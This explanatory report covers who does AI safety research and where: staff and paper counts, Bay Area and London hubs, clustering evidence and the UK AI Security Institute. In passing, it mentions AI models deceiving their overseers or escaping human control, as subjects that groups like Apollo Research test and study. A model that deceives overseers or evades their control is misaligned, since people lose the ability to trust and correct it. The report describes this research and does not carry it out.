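# Who does AI safety research, and where: the geography and demographics of the field

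## Who counts as an AI safety researcher, and how are they counted?

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. Most of it concerns misalignment (a system pursues goals that its developers did not intend), misuse (people use a capable system for purposes such as cyberattacks or weapon-making) and loss of control (people can no longer correct a system or shut it down). Some researchers try to understand the internal workings of AI models, which is called interpretability. Others test what a model can do and whether it deceives its testers, develop training methods, or write about the rules that governments and companies should adopt. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by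 2025.

Researchers in the neighbouring field of AI ethics study harms of AI to people and groups, such as discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions. The boundary between the two fields is disputed. The paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds no consensus on what makes a topic a safety topic, even though grantmakers and policymakers now treat AI safety as a category of its own. Anyone counting safety researchers first has to decide where to draw the boundary.

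Four kinds of employer hire AI safety researchers. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have their own safety teams. Some non-profits work almost entirely on safety. METR, for example, measures how long and complex a task AI systems can complete, and Redwood Research studies how to use a model safely when nobody is sure of its intentions. Universities have safety groups built around individual professors. Governments run AI safety institutes, which test AI models or study their risks. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

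Much of the field's money and staff came through two overlapping communities. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Its main funder of AI safety is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backs it, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a forum where much early writing on AI risk appeared. A main way into the field is the fellowship, a funded and mentored research programme lasting weeks or months. MATS, a large fellowship, runs in person in Berkeley and London.

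There are two ways to count AI safety researchers. A narrow count covers the staff of organisations that describe their work as AI safety, and gives roughly a thousand people. A broad count covers papers that fall under a wide definition of AI safety, or the people who wrote them, and gives tens of thousands. The two methods also put the field in different countries, which is a bigger problem than the difference in size.

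### The narrow count: staff of safety organisations

The most detailed narrow count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published on LessWrong in September 2025 as the successor to a similar 2022 post. He listed technical organisations in one spreadsheet and non-technical ones, which do policy, governance and advocacy, in another. For each organisation he recorded a founding year, a category and a number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full working time or the same amount shared among several people. He found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool. He estimated each one's size from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work, arriving at what he calls "an intuitive guess".

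McAleese counts 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organisations and 500 non-technical FTEs at 49, about 1,100 in all, up from 300 and 100 in his 2022 post. Early versions of the post gave 620 technical FTEs at 68 organisations and 489 non-technical FTEs at 45. Part of the change came from correcting an error. The technical table had listed Apart Research, which organises research hackathons, twice, with 10 FTEs and with 40, for a total of 50. After a reader asked about it, McAleese agreed that it was a mistake, and the table now has a single row of 30, though Apart's true size is still uncertain.

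McAleese's technical table has a few mid-sized teams and many small ones. The UK AI Security Institute is the largest, with 50 FTEs, followed by Anthropic with 40, METR with 31, and Google DeepMind and Apart Research with 30 each. Those five make up 30% of the total. The table has 66 active rows (one fewer than the number given in the post's text), and 38 of them have five FTEs or fewer, so misjudging a team's size by two people can halve or double its entry.

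The growth rates need more caution than the totals. An exponential curve fitted to the technical data rises by 24% a year for organisations and 21% a year for FTEs. For the non-technical data McAleese fitted a straight line and reports growth of about 30% a year, which can only be some kind of average, because a straight line's percentage growth falls over time. The larger problem is that the model gives each organisation its 2025 size in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety FTEs in 2010, the year it was founded. One reader who had been around in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were then working on existential risk from AI; the model gives about 50, and McAleese conceded that this was too high. Because sizes are fixed, the FTE curve rises only when somebody founds an organisation, so the 21% rate leaves out all hiring by existing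 organisations.

Comparing the two posts instead gives growth of about 26% a year, from 300 to 604 technical FTEs in three years. The later post uses a longer list, though, so some of that growth reflects better searching. The 2022 model predicted 484 for 2025, about 20% below the later count.

Most of the readers' objections suggest that McAleese's count is too low. It covers people at AI safety organisations, so it leaves out a university researcher who works on the robustness of language models but never uses the safety label, and someone who splits the week between safety and ordinary model evaluation. The counts for included groups can also be too low. The table gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley 10 FTEs, but a researcher there put the technical staff at about 18. At the companies, McAleese counted only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability. One reader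 was surprised at how few people this left at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another put Google DeepMind's safety team at over 40.

Coverage is thinnest for China. The technical table has only one Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. It includes nothing from Tsinghua University or the Chinese Academy of Sciences, though both are among the world's most prolific producers of safety papers under the broad definition.

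Judging by the individual corrections, McAleese's count is probably still too low, but by an unknown amount. In 2022 he estimated that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, and in 2025 he raised that to more than 100. One commenter suggested that if each update finds organisations that had already existed for years, the present list is probably missing some too, and the true total might be 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. The revision is weaker evidence than it looks, because McAleese had also changed his model. The old one assumed that an organisation grew steadily from a single FTE, while the new one starts it at full size, which raises the estimate for every past year even if no missing organisations are found.

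McAleese's list may overcount non-technical researchers. It gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, 25 FTEs, but one of the centre's own members estimated that perhaps a quarter of its work bears on the governance of very advanced AI. It also gives 15 FTEs each to the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which both do work that many people would classify as AI ethics. McAleese appears to have published no 2026 edition, so his figures describe the field as it was a year ago.

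### The broad count: papers

The standard source for counting papers is the Research Almanac, a public dashboard from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which is part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The center had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy by the time Semafor wrote about it, and the same foundation funds much of the AI safety field. Nothing suggests that this funding has biased the counts.

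ETO wrote its own definition because no authoritative one existed. It covers research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in the real world, with few harmful side effects. This includes alignment, monitoring and control of AI systems, robustness to noisy or hostile inputs, explainability, and bias in models and their data. The definition excludes research agendas, purely normative arguments about fairness, and most work on privacy-preserving machine learning and public policy. It is broader than McAleese's because it includes much of what others call AI ethics, but narrower because it leaves out much of the governance work that accounts for nearly half of his FTEs.

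A classifier, rather than human readers, labelled the tens of thousands of articles. To build it, analysts at the Georgetown centre first labelled a sample by hand, refining the definition over several rounds. The team then wrote simple rules, which it calls labelling functions, based on keywords or on facts such as the year of publication. It kept the rules with a precision of at least 74%, meaning that at least 74 of every 100 articles a rule flagged were flagged correctly. These rules put rough labels on a much larger set of articles, and the classifier learned from those labels. The team checked the classifier against a held-back set, then used it to sort every English-language AI article in ETO's database. The 74% minimum applies to each rule and does not describe the accuracy of the finished classifier. ETO asks readers to treat the results as estimates.

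ETO counts an article toward every country where at least one author lists an organisation, regardless of the author's nationality. An article with two authors in Texas and one in Tokyo counts once for the United States and once for Japan, as ETO's *Documentation* explains, so the shares of different countries overlap. ETO leaves out articles without an English title or abstract because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to get, and it warns against drawing firm conclusions about China for that reason.

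The current edition covers 2019 to 2024. The table gives ETO's figures for all articles and for "top-cited" articles, the most-cited 10% from each year. A dash means the country is outside ETO's top ten on that measure.

| Country | Articles | Growth 2019–2024 | Share of all articles | Citations per article | Top-cited articles | Share of top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 30% |
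| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 35.5 | 916 | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 32.3 | 264 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 37.8 | 313 | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 13.0 | 100 | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 3% | 39.8 | 209 | 4% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 2% | 50.9 | 230 | 4% |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 2% | 32.0 | – | – |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 2% | 25.5 | 100 | 2% |
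| Japan | 931 | 130% | 2% | 26.9 | – | – |
| Singapore | – | – | – | – | 165 | 3% |
| South Korea | – | – | – | – | 99 | 2% |

By definition, one article in ten worldwide is top-cited, so a country's own rate is a crude measure of how much its work gets noticed. The rate is 13.9% for the United States, 13.5% for China, 12.7% for Britain and 10.2% for Germany. India's output grew about sixteenfold in five years, but only 4.3% of its articles are top-cited. This is not because the articles are recent, since the ranking compares each article with others from the same year. Singapore's rate must be at least 17%, because its total output is outside the top ten and so cannot exceed Japan's 931 articles.

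The list of organisations roughly shows what the classifier includes. Carnegie Mellon University leads with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Robert Bosch, the German engineering firm, is among the ten most prolific companies with 93 articles, but Anthropic, the largest company team in McAleese's table, is not.

The American share of articles in the Almanac is much lower than it was two years ago. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, put it at 40% of about 30,000 articles, and *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, put it at 30% of about 45,000. It is now 21%. Over the same editions, the American share of top-cited articles fell from 58% to 44% to 30%, while China's share of all articles stayed at 12%.

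Slower American growth is surely part of this decline, but it doesn't explain why the number of American articles fell. Thirty per cent of 45,000 is 13,500 American articles for 2018 to 2023, and the next edition has 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. The later window replaces 2018 with 2024, when Americans published more, so the total should have risen, but it fell by well over a thousand. The cause is probably a change in the data. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the new edition uses a reworked database with more accurate information on authors' affiliations, so some articles that used to count as American evidently no longer do.

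Missing affiliations also lower every country's share, because an article with no recorded country still counts in the world total. That total must be about 56,000, since the 11,829 American articles are 21% of it. The ten largest countries together account for fewer than 32,000, even with some articles counted twice. At least 26 more countries would each have to match Japan to make up the rest, which is hard to believe. A large number of articles probably have no recorded country, and if so, the true American share is higher than 21%. Ratios between countries are safer than shares if the missing affiliations are spread about evenly across countries.

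Other broad counts give different totals, mostly because they draw the line between AI safety and AI ethics in a different place. Almost any estimate of the field's growth also depends on this choice. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that AI safety papers accepted at a set of academic venues rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). AI ethics papers, which it counted separately, rose from 318 to 1,213. Combining the two, as the Almanac largely does, nearly doubles the 2025 total but raises the 2020 total tenfold, so growth over the five years falls from 38-fold to sevenfold.

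### Two maps of the same field

McAleese did not sort his organisations by region, but anyone can do so roughly by assigning all of an organisation's FTEs to the location of its main office. These locations are mostly public knowledge, though some of the smaller groups require judgement calls. The 604 technical FTEs then divide as follows, shown beside the Almanac's shares of articles.

| Main office | Technical FTEs | Share of FTEs | Almanac share of articles |
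|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 283 | 47% | 21% (whole United States) |
| Rest of the United States | 66 | 11% | |
| Britain | 143 | 24% | 4% |
| China | 10 | 2% | 12% |
| Elsewhere | 23 | 4% | |
| No clear main office | 79 | 13% | |

The Bay Area's 283 include people at Anthropic, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire (29), MATS (20) and the Stanford Center for AI Safety (20). Britain's 143 work mainly at the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, an evaluation group with 19 people. University groups in Boston, Pittsburgh, Madison and a few other cities make up nearly all of the remaining American total. The "Elsewhere" row covers LawZero in Montreal, two groups in Prague and a firm in Zurich. The last row covers Apart Research, whose people work largely online, and a number of small groups with no obvious location.

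These shares can shift by about ten points depending on how staff are assigned to locations. Google DeepMind has safety staff in California as well as London, and counting all 30 of its FTEs in the Bay Area would raise the Bay Area's share to 52% and lower Britain's to 19%. If everyone in the last row worked in the Bay Area, its share would be 60%. No reasonable reassignment would put the Bay Area much below 45% or give China more than a very small share.

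The non-technical list has a different geography. British organisations account for about 146 of its 489 tabulated FTEs, the Bay Area for perhaps 60 to 75, the European AI Office in Brussels for 50, and four Chinese bodies for 35. Policy staff work near governments, so the field's concentration around San Francisco is mostly in technical research.

McAleese's count of technical FTEs and the Almanac's count of articles differ sharply on where the research is done. The United States has about 35 times as many technical FTEs as China, but 1.7 times as many articles and 1.8 times as many top-cited articles. Britain has 14 times as many FTEs as China but little more than a third as many articles. McAleese's technical list includes no German, Indian or Singaporean universities, though Germany publishes slightly more articles than Britain in the Almanac's count.

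Part of this gap is real. ETO counts a paper on whether a driving system still recognises a stop sign in fog as safety research, while people at METR or Redwood Research would mostly call it something else. Staff at safety non-profits also publish much of their work in blog posts and reports that are missing from an academic database, which lowers the Anglo-American share of papers. The rest of the gap comes from who compiled the list. An English-speaking author who searches for organisations that call themselves AI safety groups will find the ones that use the English label and turn up in his own network. The narrow map, with its Chinese row heavily discounted, is the better guide to where people who worry about misaligned or uncontrollable AI work, and the broad map is the better guide to which countries have researchers who could take up such work.

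### Data on the people themselves

Neither count records gender, age, race or schooling. McAleese's table lists organisations, and the Almanac links each article to an institution. A few sources come closer to counting individuals. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 conference papers by 20,690 people. It selected the papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, with a language model as a second filter, and scored each from 0 (only ethics terms) to 1 (only safety terms). It found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 in between. A doctoral student who once helped with an experiment counts as much as someone who has done nothing else for ten years, which is one reason the total of 20,690 is so far from 604. The scores describe only the papers' subject matter and give no information about the people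 who wrote them.

AI Watch is a public database of people and the positions they have held at organisations concerned with AI safety. A copy from 2024 lists 9,061 positions, often several for one person at different times. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, has ten. The end date is unknown for 6,172 positions, so the database doesn't show whether people still hold them. The application records of MATS are more detailed but cover only its applicants.

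AE Studio, a software firm with its own alignment research programme, surveyed alignment researchers in 2024. Alignment research is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom answered a LessWrong post that linked to an online form. AE Studio promised $40 to an AI safety charity for each eligible respondent and paid out just over $3,720, enough for 93 donations. Presumably the other respondents did not qualify or named no charity.

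Respondents first answered questions about their demographics, their role and their time in the field. They then completed standard psychological scales, including ones for personality, moral values, risk-taking and self-control. Finally, they said whether they agreed with a set of statements about alignment, and then whether they thought the community agreed with the same statements. Most respondents were under 30, and 84% were men. Berg and his co-authors also write that men outnumber women by about nine to one, which fits the 84% only if about 7% of respondents gave neither answer.

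The 125 respondents were not a random sample, so the 84% figure is less certain than the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about six points either way, would suggest. Respondents had to read LessWrong, consider themselves alignment researchers and be willing to fill in a long personality questionnaire for charity. Only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more, so the sample leans towards newcomers, although 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an organisation. The employers that respondents chose to name include OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, but not Google DeepMind, the British institute or any university in Asia. The survey describes the field's online English-speaking core in early 2024 reasonably well, but it is a guess for everyone else. Because it recruited respondents through LessWrong, it also cannot show what share of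 the field came through the site.

Most of the survey's respondents did not expect human-level AI within five years, but they believed that most of their colleagues did. They also thought the community valued intelligence about two and a half times as much as it did. People in the field misjudge it, so their impressions of its make-up, which are common on the forums, are a poor substitute for data.

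Berg and colleagues report neither the country nor the ethnicity of their respondents. None of the other sources fills this gap, and none gives age or education for the field as a whole. Even McAleese's table and the Almanac, where the geography seems most exact, don't record nationality. Both would count someone who grew up in Chennai, took a doctorate in Toronto and now works in San Francisco under the United States.

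## How much of the field is in the San Francisco Bay Area, and why?

By McAleese's 2025 count, organisations headquartered in the San Francisco Bay Area employ about half of technical AI safety researchers and a little under a third of the field as a whole.

Most of these people work in one of two cities on opposite sides of the bay. San Francisco has the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Goodfire. Berkeley, to the east, has most of the non-profits, including METR, Redwood Research, MATS and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field. The University of California's Center for Human-Compatible AI is also in Berkeley, and the Stanford Center for AI Safety is further south.

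### Shared offices and venues

Many of the smaller organisations work in the same few buildings. The busiest appears to be Constellation, a non-profit research centre in downtown Berkeley with 33 named staff. It runs the Astra Fellowship, which pairs newcomers with senior advisers, and its staff also support Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellowships. Established researchers can visit for three to six months, and an incubator offers founders of new organisations desks, operational help and introductions.

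Constellation's job adverts give an idea of its size. In early 2025 its *Site Operations Lead* advert described a workspace on four floors, and a version from a few weeks later described five. Its *Events Coordinator* advert, online in April 2026, gives a figure of over 200 people a week, but by June its *Facilities Coordinator / Facilities Specialist* advert gave 200 to 400 a day. Either the first figure was out of date or the second includes guests at events, and employers tend to exaggerate in adverts. Even 200 people a day is a lot compared with the 283 technical FTEs that McAleese found in the whole region. However, many of the people at Constellation are probably fellows, policy staff or visitors from elsewhere, whom he would have left out or counted in another place.

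FAR.Labs, run by the research non-profit FAR.AI, is also in downtown Berkeley but is much smaller. It had about 30 members when it first invited applications in 2023 and, according to FAR.AI's advert for a *Co-working Space Manager*, over 40 in late 2025.

Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, ran a free workspace in Berkeley from August 2021 to March 2023. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace explain the closure in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* (2023). Between 500 and 600 people had used the space, counting guests, and three organisations had their main office there: FAR.AI, AI Impacts and Encultured. Its successor, FAR.Labs, opened in Berkeley the month Lightcone's office closed. By the end of the year, FAR.Labs was hosting FAR.AI and AI Impacts, as well as MATS, according to *What's New at FAR.AI*.

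Lightcone Infrastructure also stayed, and renovated a 35,000-square-foot hotel property in the city as Lighthaven, a venue for conferences and residential programmes. Lightcone says its old office "heavily influenced" the design of Constellation and FAR.Labs. According to its *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, Lighthaven hosted more than 35 programmes and large events over a year, which needed a subsidy of about $500,000. In August 2026 Lighthaven hosted *EAGxBerkeley 2026*, an effective altruism conference whose organisers planned for around 500 people from the Bay Area alone. San Francisco has its own shared space, Mox, which staff of partner organisations such as Redwood Research can use free of charge twice a month.

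### How the concentration sustains itself

The first reason so much of the field is in the Bay Area is that anyone who wants to work on the most capable models from the inside has to join one of a few firms, and two of the leading ones have their headquarters in San Francisco. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field and found that people cannot learn some kinds of safety work outside those firms. For example, an engineer who builds a safety measure into a commercial model has to avoid making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and can learn to do this only on the company's own systems.

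The companies and the older non-profits also employ many of the field's senior researchers, who are in short supply. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so even an organisation with money to spare cannot take on many beginners. Organisations look for people who need little guidance, and find them mainly by asking trusted contacts who have worked with the candidates. The interviewees valued these references above credentials, interviews and publications. They found ordinary academic recommendations of little use, since every professor praises their own students.

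A newcomer therefore needs a few months of work beside somebody whose opinion carries weight, and fellowships provide this. Most of the large ones bring people to Berkeley in person. Constellation reports that dozens of people from its past programmes have gone on to safety jobs at METR, Redwood Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the British and American institutes. Some of those who stay in the Bay Area later found their own organisations, and they have good reasons to do so nearby, since many funders live there and so do their former colleagues, the people they are most likely to hire first. Coefficient Giving has its main office in San Francisco, and Constellation's interim chief executive used to work for it. Each new organisation adds a few more people who can supervise and vouch for newcomers, which gives later applicants more reason to move to the Bay Area.

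MATS runs fellowships, so it has a stake in the finding about references. John Teichman, who did the interviews and wrote the report, also calls it a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. But the hiring managers are describing their own practice and have no obvious reason to misreport it.

Individual careers fit the pattern. At least four of Constellation's 33 staff previously worked for British AI safety programmes or for the British government's institute. One research manager at MATS has a doctorate in marine science from Auckland and used to manage conservation programmes in South Africa. He read *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, moved to the Bay Area, and only then began to work in AI safety.

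### Does clustering make researchers more productive?

People who defend the concentration often say that researchers do better work when they are close to one another. Moretti (2021) tested this idea in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, using the patents of 109,846 American inventors. The ten largest computer science clusters held 69% of US inventors in that field. AI safety is even more concentrated, with about 70% of the technical FTEs on McAleese's list in the Bay Area and Britain alone.

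Moretti compared the number of patents an inventor produced in a year with the size of the local cluster, meaning the other inventors in the same field and city. His main estimate is an elasticity of about 0.07, so an inventor in a cluster twice as large produces about 5% more patents.

This correlation could also arise because better inventors choose bigger clusters, or because a local subsidy increases both cluster size and the number of patents. Moretti used two methods to rule out these explanations. In an event study, he followed inventors who moved between cities and checked whether their output changed only after the move. He also used an instrumental variable, a quantity that affects the size of a cluster but should not affect its inventors' output in any other way. He based it on the number of inventors in the same field whom local firms employed in other cities. He concluded that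 clustering itself made inventors more productive.

Wiebe (2026), in a comment under the same title, found errors in Moretti's code that undermined both methods. The event study did not use the variation that comes from moving, and the instrument was wrong because the code did not sort the data by city. With both corrected, neither test shows an effect. The American Economic Review (2026) published both the original paper and the comment. Wiebe also found that the code produces a slightly different dataset each time it runs. In his blog post *Moretti replication published in AER*, he adds that the result for patent quality reverses under more standard methods, so that bigger clusters produce more patents but worse ones.

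Wiebe began this work because Coefficient Giving hired him. The foundation had relied on Moretti's paper as its main evidence on technology clusters when making housing policy grants. Wiebe does not claim to have shown that clusters have no effect. The correlation remains, and in one of his corrections it is much stronger in the largest clusters. He advises changing one's mind very little because of this paper.

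Other evidence is more favourable to clusters. Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, use a different instrument, which draws on state taxes, and report that the arrival of top inventors causes local inventors to patent more. Giroud, Liu and Mueller (2024), in *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, note that the vast majority of American inventors work for firms that also have inventors in other clusters. Ideas can travel within a firm as well as across a city, so an effect that looks local may come partly from the employer. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MATS all have people in both the Bay Area and London.

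If Moretti's original figure is right after all and applies to AI safety, a researcher who moved from London to Berkeley would become about 5% more productive, since the Bay Area has about twice as many technical FTEs as Britain. That is a small gain for an intercontinental move. It is also doubtful, because patents are a poor proxy for safety research, much of which appears free online within days and is available in London as soon as it is in Berkeley. The Bay Area's real advantages are probably access to models and jobs. Patent data don't measure either, because everyone in Moretti's sample was already an inventor.

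The field has a little evidence of its own on collaboration. Pace, who helped run Lightcone's office, thought it had produced few new projects except among people who already had a long history together. He blamed this partly on the office involving only people's working lives. But before the office closed, he interviewed 16 of the people who worked there and heard of several benefits he had not known about.

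### The costs, and what defenders reply

San Francisco and Berkeley are among the most expensive places to live in the United States, which raises what non-profits there spend on salaries and office space. Lightcone's office cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors, not counting its own staff's pay. Visitors also need housing, and MATS has an employee whose duties include handling fellows' housing problems.

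The concentration in the Bay Area also excludes people who cannot move there because of a visa, family or a job. If employers rely on references from people who have worked alongside a candidate, a researcher in another country may never get such a reference, even with strong papers.

The best-known criticism of the social side comes from notes Habryka wrote in October 2022 and later published with the news of the closure. Many people in alignment had told him that they found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley and had better ideas once they left or kept their distance from the core of the community, though he did not know whether their work had really improved. He thought shared offices, including his own, had made people more anxious about who belonged to the inner circle, and he admitted giving in to pressure to keep out interesting but socially awkward people. He also acknowledged that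 some of this might be ordinary discomfort at seeing his community become more professional.

Habryka also complained that safety researchers were socially close to the people at AI companies building the most capable systems, and that some researchers presented the same work as safety research to one audience and as progress in AI to another. Several influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts or act against their authors, including over posts claiming that OpenAI did not take alignment seriously. He does not name these people, so it is unclear whether they had links to OpenAI.

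Constellation supports fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI, and people from its programmes have joined both companies and METR, which evaluates the companies' models. FAR.AI, which runs FAR.Labs, tests models for OpenAI before release. An evaluator may well go easier on friends, or on a company where they hope to work next, but there is no evidence here that such leniency has changed a published assessment.

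Constellation says that trust between people in different organisations is useful and takes longer to build than a conference lasts. An outside evaluator needs a company's consent to test an unreleased model, so a working relationship has some value. Constellation also publishes praise from its users. Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research says that no place in the world has a higher density of AI safety talent. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, says that he has never felt part of such a team anywhere else. Constellation chose these testimonials, and they come from people who liked it enough to provide one. Levine's is still of some interest because he works on the other side of the country. Visits of a few months might give outsiders many of the benefits without a permanent move, if they can get away.

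### Is the Bay Area's share rising or falling?

The number of people in the region has almost certainly risen. FAR.Labs has grown by a third since 2023, and Constellation has added a floor and many visitors. It is much harder to tell whether the region's share of the field has risen, because McAleese's list uses fixed sizes and so cannot show shifts between regions.

The largest single change since 2022 was in Britain, where the government set up an institute in 2023. Without the institute's 50 technical FTEs, the Bay Area's share would be 51% instead of 47%. MATS now has at least nine staff in London, and its chief executive, Ryan Kidd, helped found a shared safety office there. However, outside estimates may well miss recent hiring at Anthropic and OpenAI, most of which would count towards San Francisco. Most likely, the Bay Area's share has fallen by a few points since 2022, mainly because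 governments have hired elsewhere, while its workforce has kept growing.

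## How large is the British hub, and what lies beyond it in Europe and Canada?

Britain has the second-largest group of AI safety researchers after the Bay Area, with a little over a quarter of the staff on McAleese's 2025 list. The table below groups these staff by the city of their organisation's main office.

| City | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 120 | 110 | AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, Centre for the Governance of AI, Apollo Research |
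| Cambridge | 19 | 28 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, David Krueger's research group |
| Oxford | 2 | 8 | Forethought, Aligned AI |
| Unclear | 2 | – | Formation Research |

London has about 80% of the British total. Cambridge's count includes 15 technical FTEs in the group of Krueger, a machine-learning professor who left for the University of Montreal in 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), with 40 FTEs, began in Oxford but now works mainly from London. If it had stayed, Oxford would be slightly ahead of Cambridge.

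### London, Oxford and Cambridge

London has most of Britain's AI safety jobs. Google DeepMind started there in 2010 and kept its headquarters in the city after Google bought it. Apollo Research, also in London, tests whether AI models deceive the people who oversee them. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that Ryan Kidd of MATS helped to found, also hosts training programmes, as Constellation does in Berkeley. MATS has at least seven research managers in London, who coach its fellows. Several have studied or taught at nearby universities, including Imperial College, Queen Mary and Cambridge.

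Oxford was an earlier centre of the field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005, when few universities funded research on the dangers of advanced AI. The philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. No single body replaced it. GovAI, which grew up inside the institute, had already left the university in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. Forethought, a small research group, studies how very advanced AI might change society, and the Oxford Martin School has a programme on AI governance. Others went into government, including Jade Leung, who helped to build GovAI and later became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute.

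Cambridge has two university centres that study AI and existential risk. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, founded in 2012, also works on pandemics and other catastrophes, which is probably why McAleese counts only three FTEs there. The Leverhulme Centre, founded in 2016, is larger, though only part of its work concerns advanced AI. The ERA fellowship brings early-career researchers to the city for several weeks of funded, supervised work. The FTE figures understate its contribution to the supply of researchers, as they do for the Oxford groups, because most of its fellows take jobs elsewhere.

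### The AI Security Institute as an employer

McAleese's figure of 50 technical FTEs for the AI Security Institute is now much too low. By mid-2026 the institute reported more than 100 technical staff, not counting its policy, operations and strategy teams. An older page on its website gives over 30. Using 100 in McAleese's table would raise Britain's share of technical FTEs from 24% to about 30% and lower the Bay Area's to 43%. These shares don't account for recent hiring at Anthropic and OpenAI.

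Press reports differ on the institute's size and budget. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, puts its staff at roughly 100 and its government backing at £360 million. Mint's *AI oversight* mentions £240 million awarded in 2025 and a yearly budget of about £66 million. The latter matches the institute's own figure of £66 million per financial year, so the larger sums presumably cover several years. The institute also has priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

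HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute an additional £120 million, and *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, lists the same sum among the autumn Budget measures. Neither specifies how many years the money covers. If it covers three, like the grant to the AI Economics Institute in the same package, the increase would be £40 million a year, or about 60%.

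The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, how fast their systems were improving. Sunak announced the institute that November. It hired people whom the safety non-profits had rarely reached, including former intelligence officers, weapons inspectors and public health researchers. It also recruited senior staff from the companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

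Most of these people are civil servants, with some on secondment. An August 2026 advert from the AI Security Institute, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, lists pay of £65,000 to £145,000 across five levels, made up of an ordinary civil service salary and a "technical allowance". At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, or about £21,600 a year at the top level. Staff get at least 25 days' leave, and some can work from government offices in cities such as Edinburgh, Cardiff or Bristol.

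Other conditions would be unusual at a Berkeley non-profit. Staff work under the Civil Service Code and must pass a criminal record check. The advertised job also needs security clearance, for which a candidate should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. The institute says it may be able to hire people of any nationality, and Davies's career suggests that the residence rule is flexible or does not apply to every post, but the rule must still deter some foreign applicants. Joining can also cost senior figures money. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the institute, sold his Anthropic shares when he joined, and the company's value has since risen many times over.

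The institute's place in government has changed twice in under two years. In February 2025 ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime (Kyle (2025) made no mention there of ending other work, and the institute still lists alignment among its research areas). Then, in July 2026, a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that housed it. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

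The institute's leadership has also changed. Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had replaced the interim director. There are no published figures on whether other staff have left.

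### How London differs from the Bay Area

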